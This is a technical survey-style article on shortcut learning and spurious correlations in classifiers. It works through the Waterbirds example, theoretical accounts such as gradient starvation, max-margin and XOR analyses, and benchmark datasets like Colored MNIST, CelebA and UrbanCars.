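# Shortcut learning and spurious correlations in trained classifiers

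## What a shortcut is and how reliance on one is measured

Shortcut learning is the tendency of a trained model to rely on a cue that happens to accompany the right answer but has nothing to do with the task. A model that classifies photographs of birds may rely on the water behind the bird. One that detects pneumonia in chest X-rays may rely on a metal marker whose position differs from hospital to hospital. Such a model scores well as long as the cue accompanies the right answer but fails when it no longer does, often with no earlier sign of the problem in the scores its developers monitored.

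The standard comparison for shortcut learning is Clever Hans, a horse that Wilhelm von Osten, a German mathematics teacher, exhibited in the early 1900s as able to do sums and spell by tapping a hoof. A commission looked for tricks in 1904 and found none. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst took over the inquiry and varied whether the questioner knew the answer, which the demonstrations had not done. *Clever Hans*, his 1907 report, found that when Hans was shown a card with a number on it, he tapped correctly in 98% of trials if the questioner knew the number and in 8% if nobody present did. He was right 89% of the time when he could see the questioner and 6% when blinders prevented it. His cue was a slight upward jerk of the head, which questioners made without noticing when the taps reached the right number. Pfungst could control the horse's answers by making this movement on purpose.

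Hans learned to watch the questioner's head, though nobody had meant to teach him to. He got bread and carrots for stopping at the right tap, and the head was a very good guide to when to stop.

### A thousand photographs of birds

A classifier is a function that takes an input, here a photograph, and assigns a probability to each of a fixed list of labels. Standard training, called empirical risk minimization (ERM), adjusts the classifier's parameters to make the average loss over the training examples as small as possible. The usual loss is cross-entropy, which equals −ln p when the classifier gives the correct label a probability p. The loss is 0.01 when p is 0.99, 0.69 when p is 0.5, and 4.6 when p is 0.01. Every example has the same weight, and the loss does not depend on how the classifier arrived at p.

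Suppose a classifier is trained on 1,000 photographs labeled "waterbird" or "landbird". Of these, 490 show a waterbird on water, 490 a landbird on land, 10 a waterbird on land, and 10 a landbird on water. The bird's appearance is the core feature, which defines or causes the label and so stays predictive when conditions change. The background is a shortcut feature, which predicts the label in these photographs but not reliably where people will use the classifier. The statistical link between background and label is a spurious correlation.

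In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) divide such data into groups, one for each combination of a label and a value of the correlated attribute. The photographs form two majority groups of 490 each, where the background indicates the right label, and two minority groups of ten each, where it indicates the wrong one. We can compare a classifier that uses only the background with one that uses only the bird and is 95% accurate in every group.

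| | Photographs | Reads only the background | Reads only the bird |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds on water | 490 | 100% | 95% |
| Landbirds on land | 490 | 100% | 95% |
| Waterbirds on land | 10 | 0% | 95% |
| Landbirds on water | 10 | 0% | 95% |
| Average accuracy, groups as in training | 1,000 | 98% | 95% |
| Accuracy with groups of equal size | any | 50% | 95% |
| Worst-group accuracy | | 0% | 95% |

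The classifier that relies on the background is three points ahead on average accuracy, the share of all examples classified correctly when the groups appear in their training proportions. But it is 95 points behind on worst-group accuracy, the accuracy in whichever group a classifier does worst on.

Standard training minimizes average loss, which here favors the background. Suppose each classifier's confidence equals its accuracy, 0.98 for the one that reads the background and 0.95 for the one that reads the bird. The average loss is then about 0.10 for the background classifier and 0.20 for the bird classifier. Using both cues lowers the loss to about 0.05, but the combined classifier still relies on the background when the cues disagree. The background is right 49 times for every time it is wrong, and the reading of the bird only 19 times. If misreadings of the bird are equally common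 in all groups, the loss-minimizing combination therefore follows the background in these cases, with a confidence of about 72%. Its predictions match those of the background classifier on every photograph, so it also scores 0% on both minority groups.

Large networks complicate this because they can memorize twenty exceptions. The networks that Sagawa and colleagues trained in the standard way fitted at least 99.9% of the training examples in every group, so checking each group's accuracy on the training data would not have revealed a problem. On new images from Waterbirds, a composite dataset built much like the example, the networks scored 97.3% on average and 60.0% in the worst group.

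### Why an ordinary test set misses the problem

Developers normally hold back a random part of their data and test on that. A random split gives the test set the same make-up as the training set, so about 2% of the test photographs will also be exceptions, and a classifier that relies on the background will score about 98%. A test set ten times as large from the same source would measure that score more precisely but would not reveal the shortcut. Exhibitions of Clever Hans had the same flaw when the questioner knew the answer.

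In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) grouped many separately known failures under the heading of shortcuts, which are decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail to transfer to harder conditions. Their taxonomy starts with all possible decision rules and narrows them in three steps. Some rules fit the training data. Some of these also work on new data from the same distribution, and the ones that don't are cases of overfitting. Only some of the remaining rules still work when the data differ systematically from the training set, and the ones that don't are shortcuts.

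Geirhos and colleagues give a toy example in which a network learns to tell stars from moons. In the training images, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. At least three rules solve this task: using shape, using position, or counting white pixels, since the moons were smaller. More images with the same patterns cannot show which rule the network learned, but images that break one pattern at a time can. Varying the objects' size makes the pixel count unreliable, and moving them makes position unreliable. When the objects were moved, a simple fully connected network did no better than random guessing, so it had been relying on position. Geirhos and colleagues add that a convolutional network, which applies the same filters everywhere in an image, could not have taken this shortcut. Which shortcuts are easy to learn therefore depends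 on the architecture as well as the data.

Measuring reliance on a shortcut requires enough examples in which the shortcut and the label disagree. Ten photographs per minority group are too few, because a classifier with a true accuracy of 95% would score 80% or less on ten photographs about one time in twelve. This is a good reason to build test sets with equal groups, or at least with many more exceptions than the training data had. Measurement also requires group labels that record the background of each photograph, and people can't write such labels for a shortcut they haven't thought of.

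A low worst-group score does not prove a shortcut by itself, since the birds in that group may be harder to recognize. Comparing waterbirds on land with similar waterbirds on water gives better evidence, because mainly the background changes. The test also has to remove the cue completely. An early pair of blinders that Pfungst used on Hans was too small. In 39 of 108 trials nobody could tell whether the horse had seen the questioner, and he got 72% of those right. Von Osten counted them as trials without sight, which made it seem that Hans did not need to see the questioner. An image test would have the same problem if a waterbird were pasted onto grass with a rim of water still around its feet.

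### The correlation and the shortcut

Much of the literature uses "spurious correlation" and "shortcut" interchangeably, but Steinmann and colleagues (2024) distinguish them in *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders*. A spurious correlation is a correlation in the data between the target and an input feature that is irrelevant to solving the task as intended. A model has a shortcut only if it bases its decisions on such a correlation. The two classifiers in the table could have been trained on the same 1,000 photographs, with the same spurious correlation, yet only the one that relies on the background has a shortcut. Inspecting a dataset can therefore reveal potential shortcuts, but finding out whether a model uses one requires testing the model.

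The taxonomy sorts the correlations by origin. World-induced correlations exist outside the dataset. For example, waterbirds spend more time near water, so even a fair sample of the world's birds would contain that link. Sampling-induced correlations come from how the data was collected, as when only the waterbird pictures carry a photographer's signature. Most of these are accidental, but an attacker can create one deliberately by adding a pattern, called a backdoor trigger, to some training examples so that the trained model gives a chosen label whenever the pattern appears. The taxonomy also divides detection methods by what they examine (performance, responses to altered inputs, explanations of the model's decisions, or causal structure) and mitigation methods by whether they act on the data, the model or its use after training.

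Some papers use these terms differently. *Spurious Features Everywhere* (2022) reserves "spurious feature" for a correlated feature that the classifier has learned, and calls it harmful only if it is enough to trigger the class when the object is absent. In one of its examples, a classifier labels bees on a bird feeder as "hummingbird". The stricter test has some merit, since people use context too, and a classifier that is slightly more confident about a duck when it is on a pond is not obviously making a mistake.

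### What "spurious" means

Researchers disagree about whether a perfect correlation can be spurious. In *Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (2024), a survey later retitled *The Clever Hans Mirage*, Ye, Zheng and colleagues define spurious correlations in a way that requires the same attribute to occur with more than one label. If the twenty exceptions were removed from the bird photographs, water would appear only with waterbirds, and the correlation would no longer meet this definition. Steinmann and colleagues object that the strength of a correlation should not decide whether it is spurious, and they are surely right about the concept. A classifier trained on the remaining 980 photographs would need to use the bird even less. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (2026) proves, for a small network on one simple task, that the spurious feature inevitably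 dominates when the correlation is as strong as possible. The narrower definition is convenient, however, because a perfect correlation leaves the minority groups empty, and worst-group accuracy cannot be computed until somebody collects exceptions elsewhere.

Researchers also disagree about what "spurious" means. In statistics, a spurious correlation is a non-causal one, produced by chance or a third variable. Bell and Wang (2026), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, read 287 papers on spurious correlations and found that only 12 of them, or 4%, used the causal sense. 44% described the correlation as one that does not generalize to other data, 36% as irrelevant to the task, 28% as harmful to rely on, and 18% as one a human would not use. A paper could be counted in more than one category.

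The choice of meaning matters because different meanings of "spurious" can pick out different correlations. The height of the tide and the brightness of the night are correlated because the moon drives both. This correlation is spurious in the causal sense, but it is stable, and a model could safely predict one from the other. Conversely, a correlation can hold up on new data and still cause harm. Messages that mention minority groups are abusive more often, but a filter that relies on this correlation will penalize harmless mentions of those groups. Bell and Wang also point out that no correlation survives every possible change of distribution, so "does not generalize" means little until someone specifies which changes count.

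Definitions of a shortcut also conflict in object recognition. *Salient ImageNet* (Singla and Feizi, 2021) defines a core attribute as one that is always part of the object, and a spurious attribute as one that only tends to appear alongside it. An animal's skin is core by this definition, but Geirhos and colleagues count relying on skin texture while ignoring shape as a shortcut, as when a network classifies a cat with an elephant's skin as an elephant. Singla and Feizi call even the formal version of their definition incomplete.

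Attempts at exact definitions run into similar trouble. *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* (2026), which studies software that picks the best algorithm for a given problem, splits the input into a core part and a spurious part. During training, the spurious part carries information about the target that the core part lacks, but in deployment it carries none. This definition fits a photographer's signature well, but it would exclude a world-induced correlation like the one between water and waterbirds, because water is still evidence of waterbirds in the wild.

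Li, Gai and Zhang (2026), in *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective*, find that the field still has no unified definition of a shortcut, and offer one that is relative to a particular model. In the bird example, their measure compares the labels a classifier gives to pairs of photographs. Two photographs of the same kind of bird on different backgrounds should get the same label, and two of different kinds on the same background should get different labels. The "shortcut bias" is the average of the error rates on these two kinds of pair. The classifier that uses only the background scores 1, the maximum, and one that always identifies the bird correctly scores 0. But the classifier that uses only the bird and is right 95% of the time scores about 0.1, because its ordinary mistakes also count. Li and colleagues prove that, where a core feature exists, any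 classifier with an accuracy strictly between 0% and 100% has some shortcut feature in their sense. The measure is therefore poor at distinguishing reliance on the background from ordinary error.

Text shows most clearly why a formula alone is not enough to define a shortcut. In "the pizza was amazing", both "pizza" and "amazing" may correlate with positive reviews, but replacing "pizza" with "movie" leaves the review positive, while replacing "amazing" with "greasy" does not. Gardner and colleagues argued in 2021 that every correlation between a single word and a label is spurious, since context can always reverse what a word contributes. Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, tested this idea on a toy grammar for restaurant reviews. Single words in that grammar stop correlating with the label only if no dish is more popular than another and exactly half the sentences of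 each sentiment use a negation. This implies that practically every word in real text will correlate with the label. When the toy grammar does meet those conditions, a negation is uncorrelated with the label, even though adding one still flips the review's sentiment.

Joshi, Pan and He (2022), in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, separate features that are irrelevant to the label from features on which the label partly depends, and argue that the second kind is more common in language. The distinction matters for any attempt to stop a classifier from relying on spurious features, because a classifier can ignore the name of the dish and lose nothing, but one that ignored "not" would misread many reviews. Eisenstein concludes that spuriousness cannot be meaningfully defined without knowledge of the domain. The bird photographs also require such knowledge, since the water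 would be the core feature and the bird the shortcut if the task were to recognize habitats.

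## Mathematical analyses of why training favours the easier feature

In the example of the thousand bird photographs, the classifier relied on the background because the background was right more often than its reading of the bird. That difference in accuracy can't be the whole explanation, because a bird's appearance is enough to identify it, and a classifier that read the bird perfectly would have a lower training loss than any classifier that relied on the background. Networks trained on Waterbirds rely on the background anyway. Several groups of researchers have looked for the reason in the training procedure, using models simple enough for them to prove what training does.

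### Gradient starvation

Training usually uses gradient descent, which changes a model's weights in many small steps, each in the direction that lowers the loss fastest. With two classes, coded +1 and −1, the model outputs a score, and an example's margin is that score multiplied by its label. The margin is positive when the classification is right, and it grows with the model's confidence in the correct class. Cross-entropy is then the logistic loss, ln(1 + e⁻ᵐ) for a margin m. The steeper this curve is at an example's margin, the more the example affects the weights. The steepness is 1/(1 + eᵐ), which is 0.5 at a margin of 0, 0.12 at a margin of 2 and 0.018 at a margin of 4. Examples that the model already classifies correctly and confidently therefore have very little influence on what it learns next.

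Suppose a model has one weight for the background and one for the bird, and each cue takes the value +1 or −1. At the start every margin is 0, and the 1,000 photographs together pull the bird weight upward with a force of 500. Suppose the model then learns the background faster, and the background alone brings the 980 majority photographs to a margin of 3.9. Each of them now pulls with a force of 0.02, for a total of 19.6. The 20 exceptions have a margin of −3.9 and each pull with a force of 0.98, also for a total of 19.6. These forces cancel on the background weight, so it stops growing. They add up to 39 on the bird weight, less than a tenth of the original 500, and half of that comes from the 20 exceptions.

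*On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) introduced the term "gradient starvation" for what happens when one feature appears in every example of a class and another in only some of them. The frequent feature uses up the gradient, so the network learns the rare one more slowly. In *Gradient Starvation* (2020), Pezeshki and colleagues extended the analysis to features that differ in strength, meaning roughly how prominent they are across the training data. They studied extremely wide networks, whose output stays close to a linear function of the weights throughout training. They say one feature starves another if strengthening the first lowers the network's response to the second at the end of training, and they prove that this happens when two features of unequal strength appear in some of the same examples.

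One of their experiments used two crescents of points and a two-layer network with 500 hidden units. When no straight line could separate the crescents, the network learned a curved boundary that used both coordinates. When the researchers shifted the points just enough for a straight line to separate them, the network used almost only the horizontal coordinate, and its boundary ran very close to the points. Longer training, several standard regularizers and a different optimizer did not restore the curved boundary.

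Their results on colored handwritten digits are weaker evidence. Standard training reached 91.1% accuracy on the training images but 23.7% on test images that reversed the link between color and label, while a network trained on gray images reached 73.0%. A quarter of the labels are deliberately wrong, so the digit's shape can match the label only 75% of the time, whereas the color matches it about 85% of the time in training. Minimizing average loss would therefore favor color even without starvation. CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits, is a fairer test because the hair color that the network must recognize is visible in the picture. Blond men make up 0.85% of the training images. Standard training reached 94.6% accuracy on average and 40.4% in the worst group. Starvation would produce this pattern, but so would other mechanisms.

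Pezeshki and colleagues repeat a thought experiment about a network that studies a chess book in which a red arrow marks the best move in every position. Learning the arrows does no harm in itself, but the arrows account for every move in the book, so no error remains to push the network toward learning chess. Pezeshki and colleagues therefore propose spectral decoupling, a penalty on large scores that tries to keep the gradient from dying out rather than to remove the shortcut. They also note that gradient starvation can protect against overfitting if the strong feature stays reliable, because the network ignores the weaker ones. Li, Kumar and Pathak (2025), in *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions*, use the same mechanism to argue for classifiers that have to model the whole input.

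### Why a perfect core feature does not prevent a shortcut

Other analyses examine where training would end up if it continued forever. The logistic loss never reaches zero, so gradient descent keeps enlarging the weights of a linear classifier even after it gets every training example right. Soudry and colleagues proved in 2018 that the direction of the weights then approaches that of the max-margin classifier. This classifier has the smallest norm (the square root of the sum of the squared weights) of all those that give every training example a margin of at least 1. Whether training ends in a shortcut therefore depends on whether using the shortcut allows a smaller norm.

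Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020), in *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, chose tasks that standard training ought to solve. The core feature predicts the label perfectly, and a linear boundary is enough to separate the classes. The shortcut takes two values, predicts the label imperfectly, and is independent of the core feature given the label. In the simplest such task, the core feature is always exactly +1 or −1, and the max-margin classifier does not use the shortcut, however strongly it correlates with the label.

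But real birds vary in how easy they are to recognize, which changes the result. Suppose the core feature, multiplied by the label, is 1 for a clear bird and 0.1 for a hard one. The 980 majority photographs include some hard birds, while the 20 exceptions all happen to be clear. A classifier that uses only the bird needs a weight of 10 to give the hard birds a margin of 1. With weights of 1.82 on the bird and 0.82 on the background, a hard bird on its usual background has a margin of 0.18 + 0.82 = 1, and a clear bird on the unusual background has a margin of 1.82 − 0.82 = 1. These weights have a norm of about 2 rather than 10, so the max-margin classifier uses the background. It then misclassifies a hard bird on the unusual background, where the margin is 0.18 − 0.82 = −0.64.

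Nagarajan and colleagues call this imbalance a geometric skew. In experiments on handwritten digits and small photographs, they found that the norm needed to separate the classes grew with the number of training examples, which they suspect is because larger samples contain harder cases. Fitting a small minority group then takes a much smaller norm than fitting the whole dataset. Let r be the norm needed to fit the minority divided by the norm needed to fit everything, using the core feature alone in both cases. For a shortcut with values +1 and −1, they prove that the weight on it lies between 1 − 2√r and 1/r − 1. As the minority shrinks, r falls toward 0 and the lower bound rises toward 1. Reversing the shortcut then reduces the margin by about 2, enough to turn a margin of 1 into an error. If r is close to 1, the upper bound forces the weight toward 0.

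Nagarajan and colleagues also identified a statistical skew, which arises even in tasks without a geometric skew. The first step of gradient descent moves the weights toward the average example. In the simplest task, with the proportions of the bird photographs, this raises the background weight by 0.96 for every 1 added to the bird weight. Later steps correct the imbalance very slowly, because the gradient shrinks as the margins grow. This case has an exact solution for the exponential loss, which is closely related to the logistic loss. The background weight levels off at about 1.9, while the bird weight grows with the logarithm of training time. The background weight is 34% of the bird weight after 1,000 units of time and still 16% after a million. Nagarajan and colleagues prove that, in any of their tasks without a geometric skew, the shortcut's relative contribution shrinks only in proportion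 to 1/ln t, where t is training time, and that a stronger correlation makes this contribution larger throughout training.

The leftover background weight causes no errors in the simplest task, because the bird weight is always larger, but it does cause errors when birds are harder to recognise, or backgrounds more vivid, than in training. To test for the effect in real networks, Nagarajan and colleagues made two copies of each image, one in which the shortcut agreed with the label and one in which it did not. They then duplicated the agreeing copies until there were ten times as many of them as of the others. Duplicates leave the geometry unchanged, so any extra reliance on the shortcut had to come from the statistical skew. Networks trained on the duplicated data were more vulnerable to changes in the shortcut, on both digits and small photographs.

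### Memorizing the exceptions

*Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy* (Puli, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) analyses a classifier that can also memorize. Each example contains a core feature that always equals the label, a shortcut ten times as large, and 298 columns of random noise. The shortcut agreed with the label in 90% of the training distribution and 10% of the test distribution. A linear model trained on 1,000 examples classified all of them correctly but got fewer than 40% of the test examples right, although the core feature alone would have given 100%. On new examples, the model was right about 90% of the time when the shortcut matched the label and about 30% of the time when it did not.

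Training again favours the shortcut because using it requires a smaller weight norm. The shortcut has size 10, so a weight of only 0.1 adds 1 to the margin and fits the majority. The model can then fit each exception by adding a small multiple of that example's own noise to its weights. With d columns of noise, this raises the example's own margin in proportion to d, but disturbs the margins of other examples only in proportion to √d. Raising the margins of k exceptions by m adds roughly m²k/d to the squared norm. For 20 exceptions, 2,000 columns of noise and m = 2, that is 0.04, plus 0.01 for the shortcut. Interference between examples raises the total to a little over 0.1, compared with 1 for using the core feature alone. The memorized noise doesn't help the model classify new exceptions, because their noise is different.

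Puli and colleagues prove that the shortcut contributes more than the core feature when the exceptions make up less than a tenth of the data, there are enough noise columns, and the shortcut is large enough. This holds even for models with fewer weights than training examples. The result depends heavily on the shortcut's size, which they chose to reproduce the common observation that networks learn shortcuts first. They also prove that, with fewer weights than examples, a classifier that gives every training example the same margin must use the core feature alone. They therefore propose losses, called margin control, that discourage margins above a set level.

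The difficulty of memorization, m²k/d, falls as a model gains features to memorize with, while the difficulty of using the core feature stays the same. This suggests that larger models should be more prone to shortcuts. Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020), in *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations*, found such an effect on two image datasets. When training gave minority examples extra weight in the loss, making models much larger than needed to fit the training data could raise the error on minority groups even as it lowered the average error. A small model cannot memorize the minority examples, so the extra weight pushes it toward the core feature, but a large model can drive the loss on those examples to zero by memorizing them. Without the extra weight, models of every size did badly on the minority.

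The same study found that the effect depends on how far the majority outnumbers the minority and how clearly the shortcut stands out from noise. Its analysis of a linear model attributes the effect to a tendency to memorize as few examples as possible. Using the shortcut means memorizing 20 of the bird photographs, whereas ignoring it could mean memorizing many more if the birds are hard to identify. This explains why discarding majority examples until the groups are equal works better than giving the minority more weight, even though it wastes data. Once the groups are equal, the shortcut is wrong for half of the remaining examples, so using it no longer reduces the number to memorize.

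It is less clear how far this generalizes. Pham, Chan and colleagues point out in *Effect of Model Size on Worst-group Generalization* that the evidence against large models comes from settings with group labels. *How does overparametrization affect performance on minority groups?* (2022) analyzes a regression model with two groups and finds that overparameterization generally improves minority-group performance or keeps it stable. Its results also support the view, however, that discarding majority data helps large models.

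The choice of loss may partly explain the difference. Squared error penalizes a score for overshooting its target, which the logistic loss never does. On the data of Puli and colleagues, a least-squares fit without regularization would put all its weight on the core feature, because that fits every label exactly. Bombari and Mondelli (2025), in *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression*, prove a similar result for linear regression with noisy labels, where unregularized least squares learns no spurious correlation on average. Adding a ridge penalty, which keeps the weights small, introduces a shortcut. If a core and a spurious feature have a correlation of 0.9 and true weights of 1 and 0, a penalty of 0.1 changes the fitted weights to about 0.73 and 0.23, because splitting the weight between two similar features gives a smaller norm than putting it all on one.

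Bombari and Mondelli prove that the penalty with the lowest error on ordinary test data lies in a range where a larger penalty means more reliance on the spurious feature. Removing the penalty therefore raises ordinary test error, while tuning it on a random split leaves some reliance on the shortcut. They also show that, in one kind of nonlinear model, the degree of overparameterization acts like a change in the penalty, so the effect of model size in regression comes partly through implicit regularization.

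### The XOR theorem

These analyses treat the model as linear, or as nearly linear in its weights, and give it the core feature mostly ready-made, whereas a real network has to construct that feature from raw inputs. In *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, LaBonte and Muthukumar study one such case and prove, without simplifying the training procedure, that SGD prioritizes the spurious feature.

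Each input is a list of d numbers, each +1 or −1. The label is the "exclusive or" (XOR) of the first two, −x₁x₂, which is +1 if they differ and −1 if they are the same. Neither number alone carries any information about the label, so a network has to combine them. The third number is the shortcut, which equals the label with probability 1 − λ, where λ is the minority share and would be 0.02 for the bird photographs. The other d − 3 numbers are noise.

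The network has two layers. Each neuron computes a weighted sum of the inputs, replaces a negative result with zero (ReLU) and multiplies the result by an output weight. The network's score is the average over all neurons. Four neurons are enough to compute XOR perfectly, so a failure to learn it would not be due to the network's size. LaBonte and Muthukumar train both layers on the logistic loss with stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which estimates the gradient at each step from a batch of examples. They use new data for every batch.

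The network initially learns the shortcut faster because the shortcut is linear. While the scores are still close to zero, all examples contribute about equally to the gradient, and the gradient on a neuron's shortcut weight is proportional to the neuron's output weight times (½ − λ), which is substantial from the first step. The gradient on the XOR signal depends on how much of that signal the neuron already contains, which is almost none after random initialization. Both can grow exponentially, but the initial gradient on the shortcut is larger by a factor of about √d, ignoring logarithmic factors.

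Training then passes through these phases:

| Phase | Approximate length in steps, for learning rate η | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Ia | √(log d / d) / η | Each neuron's shortcut weight takes the same sign as its output weight |
| Ib | log log d / η | The shortcut weights grow exponentially until the network's prediction equals x₃ on almost every input |
| II | (log d / log log d + log(1/θ)) / η, where θ is the size of the initial weights | Shortcut growth slows, and the signal stays suppressed |

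Gradient starvation occurs again in phase II, this time in a network that learns its own features. Majority examples have large positive margins, and minority examples have negative margins of about the same size. The majority examples now contribute little to the gradient, and the growth rate of the signal shrinks exponentially as the margins increase.

The main result, Theorem 3.2, is that with high probability training ends with majority accuracy of at least 1 − d⁻ᶜ and minority accuracy of at most d⁻ᶜ, for some constant c. As d grows, these tend to 1 and 0 respectively. With suitable initial weights, training uses about as many examples as the same kind of network needs to learn XOR without a shortcut, so the failure is not due to too little data for the core task.

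The theorem requires λ to be much smaller than 1/log d, so the minority share has to shrink toward zero as the inputs get longer. Only phase II needs this condition. The pulls on the shortcut weight cancel at a margin of ln((1 − λ)/λ), which was 3.9 in the bird photographs, and the condition keeps the network from reaching that margin during the training that the theorem covers. If λ is constant, the shortcut weight eventually overshoots this point and starts to shrink, which weakens the suppression of the signal.

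LaBonte and Muthukumar offer preliminary evidence that the network then learns XOR. In simulations with d = 100 and ten neurons, several neurons learned the signal around step 500 when λ was large enough. In similar runs with 50 neurons, the network eventually classified both groups perfectly. It also retained the shortcut, with some neurons specializing in the signal and others in the shortcut. This supports the assumption behind last-layer retraining, a method that reweights features the network already has. The length of phase I also matters for Just Train Twice, a method that treats the mistakes of a briefly trained model as likely minority examples. Before phase I ends, those mistakes may not correspond to minority examples.

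They also derive a formula for the time at which the signal overtakes the shortcut in an idealized single neuron. If the signal starts at 0.01, this takes about 13 units of time (steps multiplied by the learning rate) for λ = 0.1, 35 for λ = 0.02 and 400 for λ = 0.001. In this idealization, rare exceptions delay learning of the core feature but never prevent it. The steady supply of new examples matters because a network that repeatedly sees the same 20 exceptions can memorize them instead of learning the core feature.

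Li and colleagues, who defined shortcuts relative to a particular model, treat training examples as players in an evolutionary game, where an example does well if its gradient agrees with the average gradient of the batch. They conclude that gradient descent on the full dataset favors shortcuts, while SGD on small batches favors core features, because random variation between batches changes which outcome is stable. This seems to contradict LaBonte and Muthukumar's theorem, but the two results rest on different assumptions and can both be true. LaBonte and Muthukumar also use batches, but their proof requires very large ones so that the variation between them is negligible. Li and colleagues also assume that the network already contains subnetworks specialized for different features, whereas the XOR analysis begins with random weights. Neither result establishes what ordinary batch sizes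 do in a deep network.

### From the theorems to real networks

These proofs identify a cause exactly. An experiment can show that a network relies on the background, but it is hard to tell whether starvation, norm or memorization was responsible. However, the proofs apply only to very simple settings. LaBonte and Muthukumar note that theirs assumes two layers, no reuse of data, inputs made only of +1 and −1, and a single shortcut competing with a single signal. The other proofs are for linear models or for networks that behave like linear ones.

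All of these analyses also define the shortcut in advance and specify what makes it easy to learn. The shortcut has the larger strength for Pezeshki and colleagues, the larger size for Puli and colleagues, and the simpler formula in the XOR model. In a photograph of a bird, the background covers thousands of pixels, and nobody can calculate from the pixels alone whether a deep network will learn the background more easily than the bird. The theorems explain what happens once one feature is easier, but they cannot predict which feature that will be in a new dataset.

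Nagarajan and colleagues conclude that classifiers fail under spurious correlations through more than one mechanism, even in the simplest tasks, and leave open whether a single remedy could address them all. For example, longer training gradually reduces the statistical skew they identify, but it also brings a classifier closer to the max-margin solution, where their other skew, the geometric one, causes failure.

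## Controlled experiments with planted shortcuts

The proofs assume that one feature is easier to learn than another. Experimenters test which feature a real network uses by building datasets in which they know every cue and how well it predicts the label. Of the six datasets that recur in this literature, Colored MNIST, Waterbirds and UrbanCars have planted shortcuts, while the correlations in CelebA, Camelyon17 and CivilComments were already in the data.

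### The benchmark datasets

| Dataset | Label | Possible shortcut | Link in the training data | Training examples | Smallest group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST | Digit below 5 or not | Red or green ink | Color matches label in 80% of one half, 90% of the other | 60,000 | About 4,500 |
| Waterbirds | Waterbird or landbird | Background | 95% of each kind on the matching background | 4,795 | 56 |
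| UrbanCars | Urban or country car | Background, and an object beside the car | Each matches the label in 95% of images | 8,000 | About 10 |
| CelebA | Blond or dark hair | Gender | 98% of men and 76% of women have dark hair | 162,770 | 1,387 |
| Camelyon17 | Tumor or no tumor | Anything specific to a hospital | Unknown | 302,436 | No groups defined |
| CivilComments | Toxic or not | Mention of a demographic group | Varies by group | 269,038 | Varies by group |

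*Invariant Risk Minimization* (2019) introduced Colored MNIST, which adds color to a standard collection of handwritten digits. The experimenters flip a quarter of the labels at random, then color most of the training digits to match their final labels. In the version that *Invariant Risk Minimization Games* (2020) describes, the color doesn't match the label in 20% of one training set, 10% of the other and 90% of the test images. The flipped labels make color a better guide than shape during training, so Colored MNIST cannot be used to test whether networks favor easy features over equally reliable ones.

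For Waterbirds, Sagawa and colleagues cut birds out of photographs from CUB, a collection covering 200 species, and pasted them onto pictures of water (oceans and lakes) or land (bamboo and broadleaf forests). *Language-assisted Vision Model Debugger* (2023) gives the proportions in the training set as 73% landbirds on land, 22% waterbirds on water, 4% landbirds on water and 1% waterbirds on land. In the validation and test sets, half of each kind of bird appears on each background, so developers can tune on balanced data, which they would not get by setting aside part of the training set.

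Waterbirds also mislabels western meadowlarks and eastern towhees, which are landbirds, as waterbirds, apparently because their names contain "tern". Some CUB photographs also appear in ImageNet, the large photograph collection on which most of the tested networks were first trained. A network may therefore have already been trained on a photograph of a test bird against its original background.

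The UrbanCars dataset contains two shortcuts. Each image combines a car, a background and an object, and the background and object each usually match the label, independently of each other (*Inference Dynamics*, 2026). Both are mismatched in only 0.25% of training images, or about 20 images. *Peel, Don't Whack* (2026) trained ResNet-50, a widely used convolutional network, on this data in the standard way. The network's accuracy was 98.5% on images with the same proportions of matched and mismatched cues as the training set. Accuracy was 8.3 points lower when only the background was mismatched, 10.1 points lower when only the object was, and 61.4 points lower when both were. If the two effects added up, the combined drop would be about 18 points. Either cue can largely make up for the other, so testing one cue at a time would badly underestimate the network's reliance on shortcuts.

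CelebA is less like the bird example than it seems, because most women in the dataset, like most men, have dark hair. A classifier that used only gender would therefore label everyone dark-haired and be right about 85% of the time. Gender is useful mainly as evidence that a man is not blond. Networks do badly on blond men, but perhaps partly because blond hair is rare in the training data.

Camelyon17 and CivilComments belong to *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020), a collection of benchmarks built from real-world data. Camelyon17 consists of 96-by-96-pixel images of tissue. Each label records whether the central 32-by-32 region contains tumor (*If your data distribution shifts, use self-learning*, 2021). The training images come from three hospitals, the validation images from a fourth and the test images from a fifth. *Pareto Invariant Risk Minimization* (2022) lists the set sizes.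 Nobody has labeled a particular shortcut in these images, so lower accuracy at the fifth hospital could be due to a shortcut or to images that look unfamiliar.

CivilComments is drawn from 1.8 million online comments (*Bridging Explainability and Embeddings*, 2024). The benchmark version compares accuracy across comments that mention any of eight demographic groups.

### When two cues predict the label equally well

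Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, gave networks several features that each predicted the label perfectly and differed only in complexity. In one dataset, each example was a list of 50 numbers, one for each feature. The simple feature was between 0.1 and 1 for positive examples and between −1 and −0.1 for negative ones, so one threshold separated the classes. For each of the other 49 features, the classes alternated in five stripes, which took four thresholds to separate. The researchers then mixed the 50 numbers together with a random rotation.

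To find out which features a trained network used, Shah and colleagues shuffled a feature's values among the test examples, which broke its link with the label. With the simple feature shuffled, the network ranked positive examples above negative ones no better than chance. Shuffling all the striped features at once had no effect, even in a version with 249 of them. Networks trained without the simple feature learned the striped features and reached 100% accuracy, so a lack of size or data had not kept the networks trained with it from learning them too.

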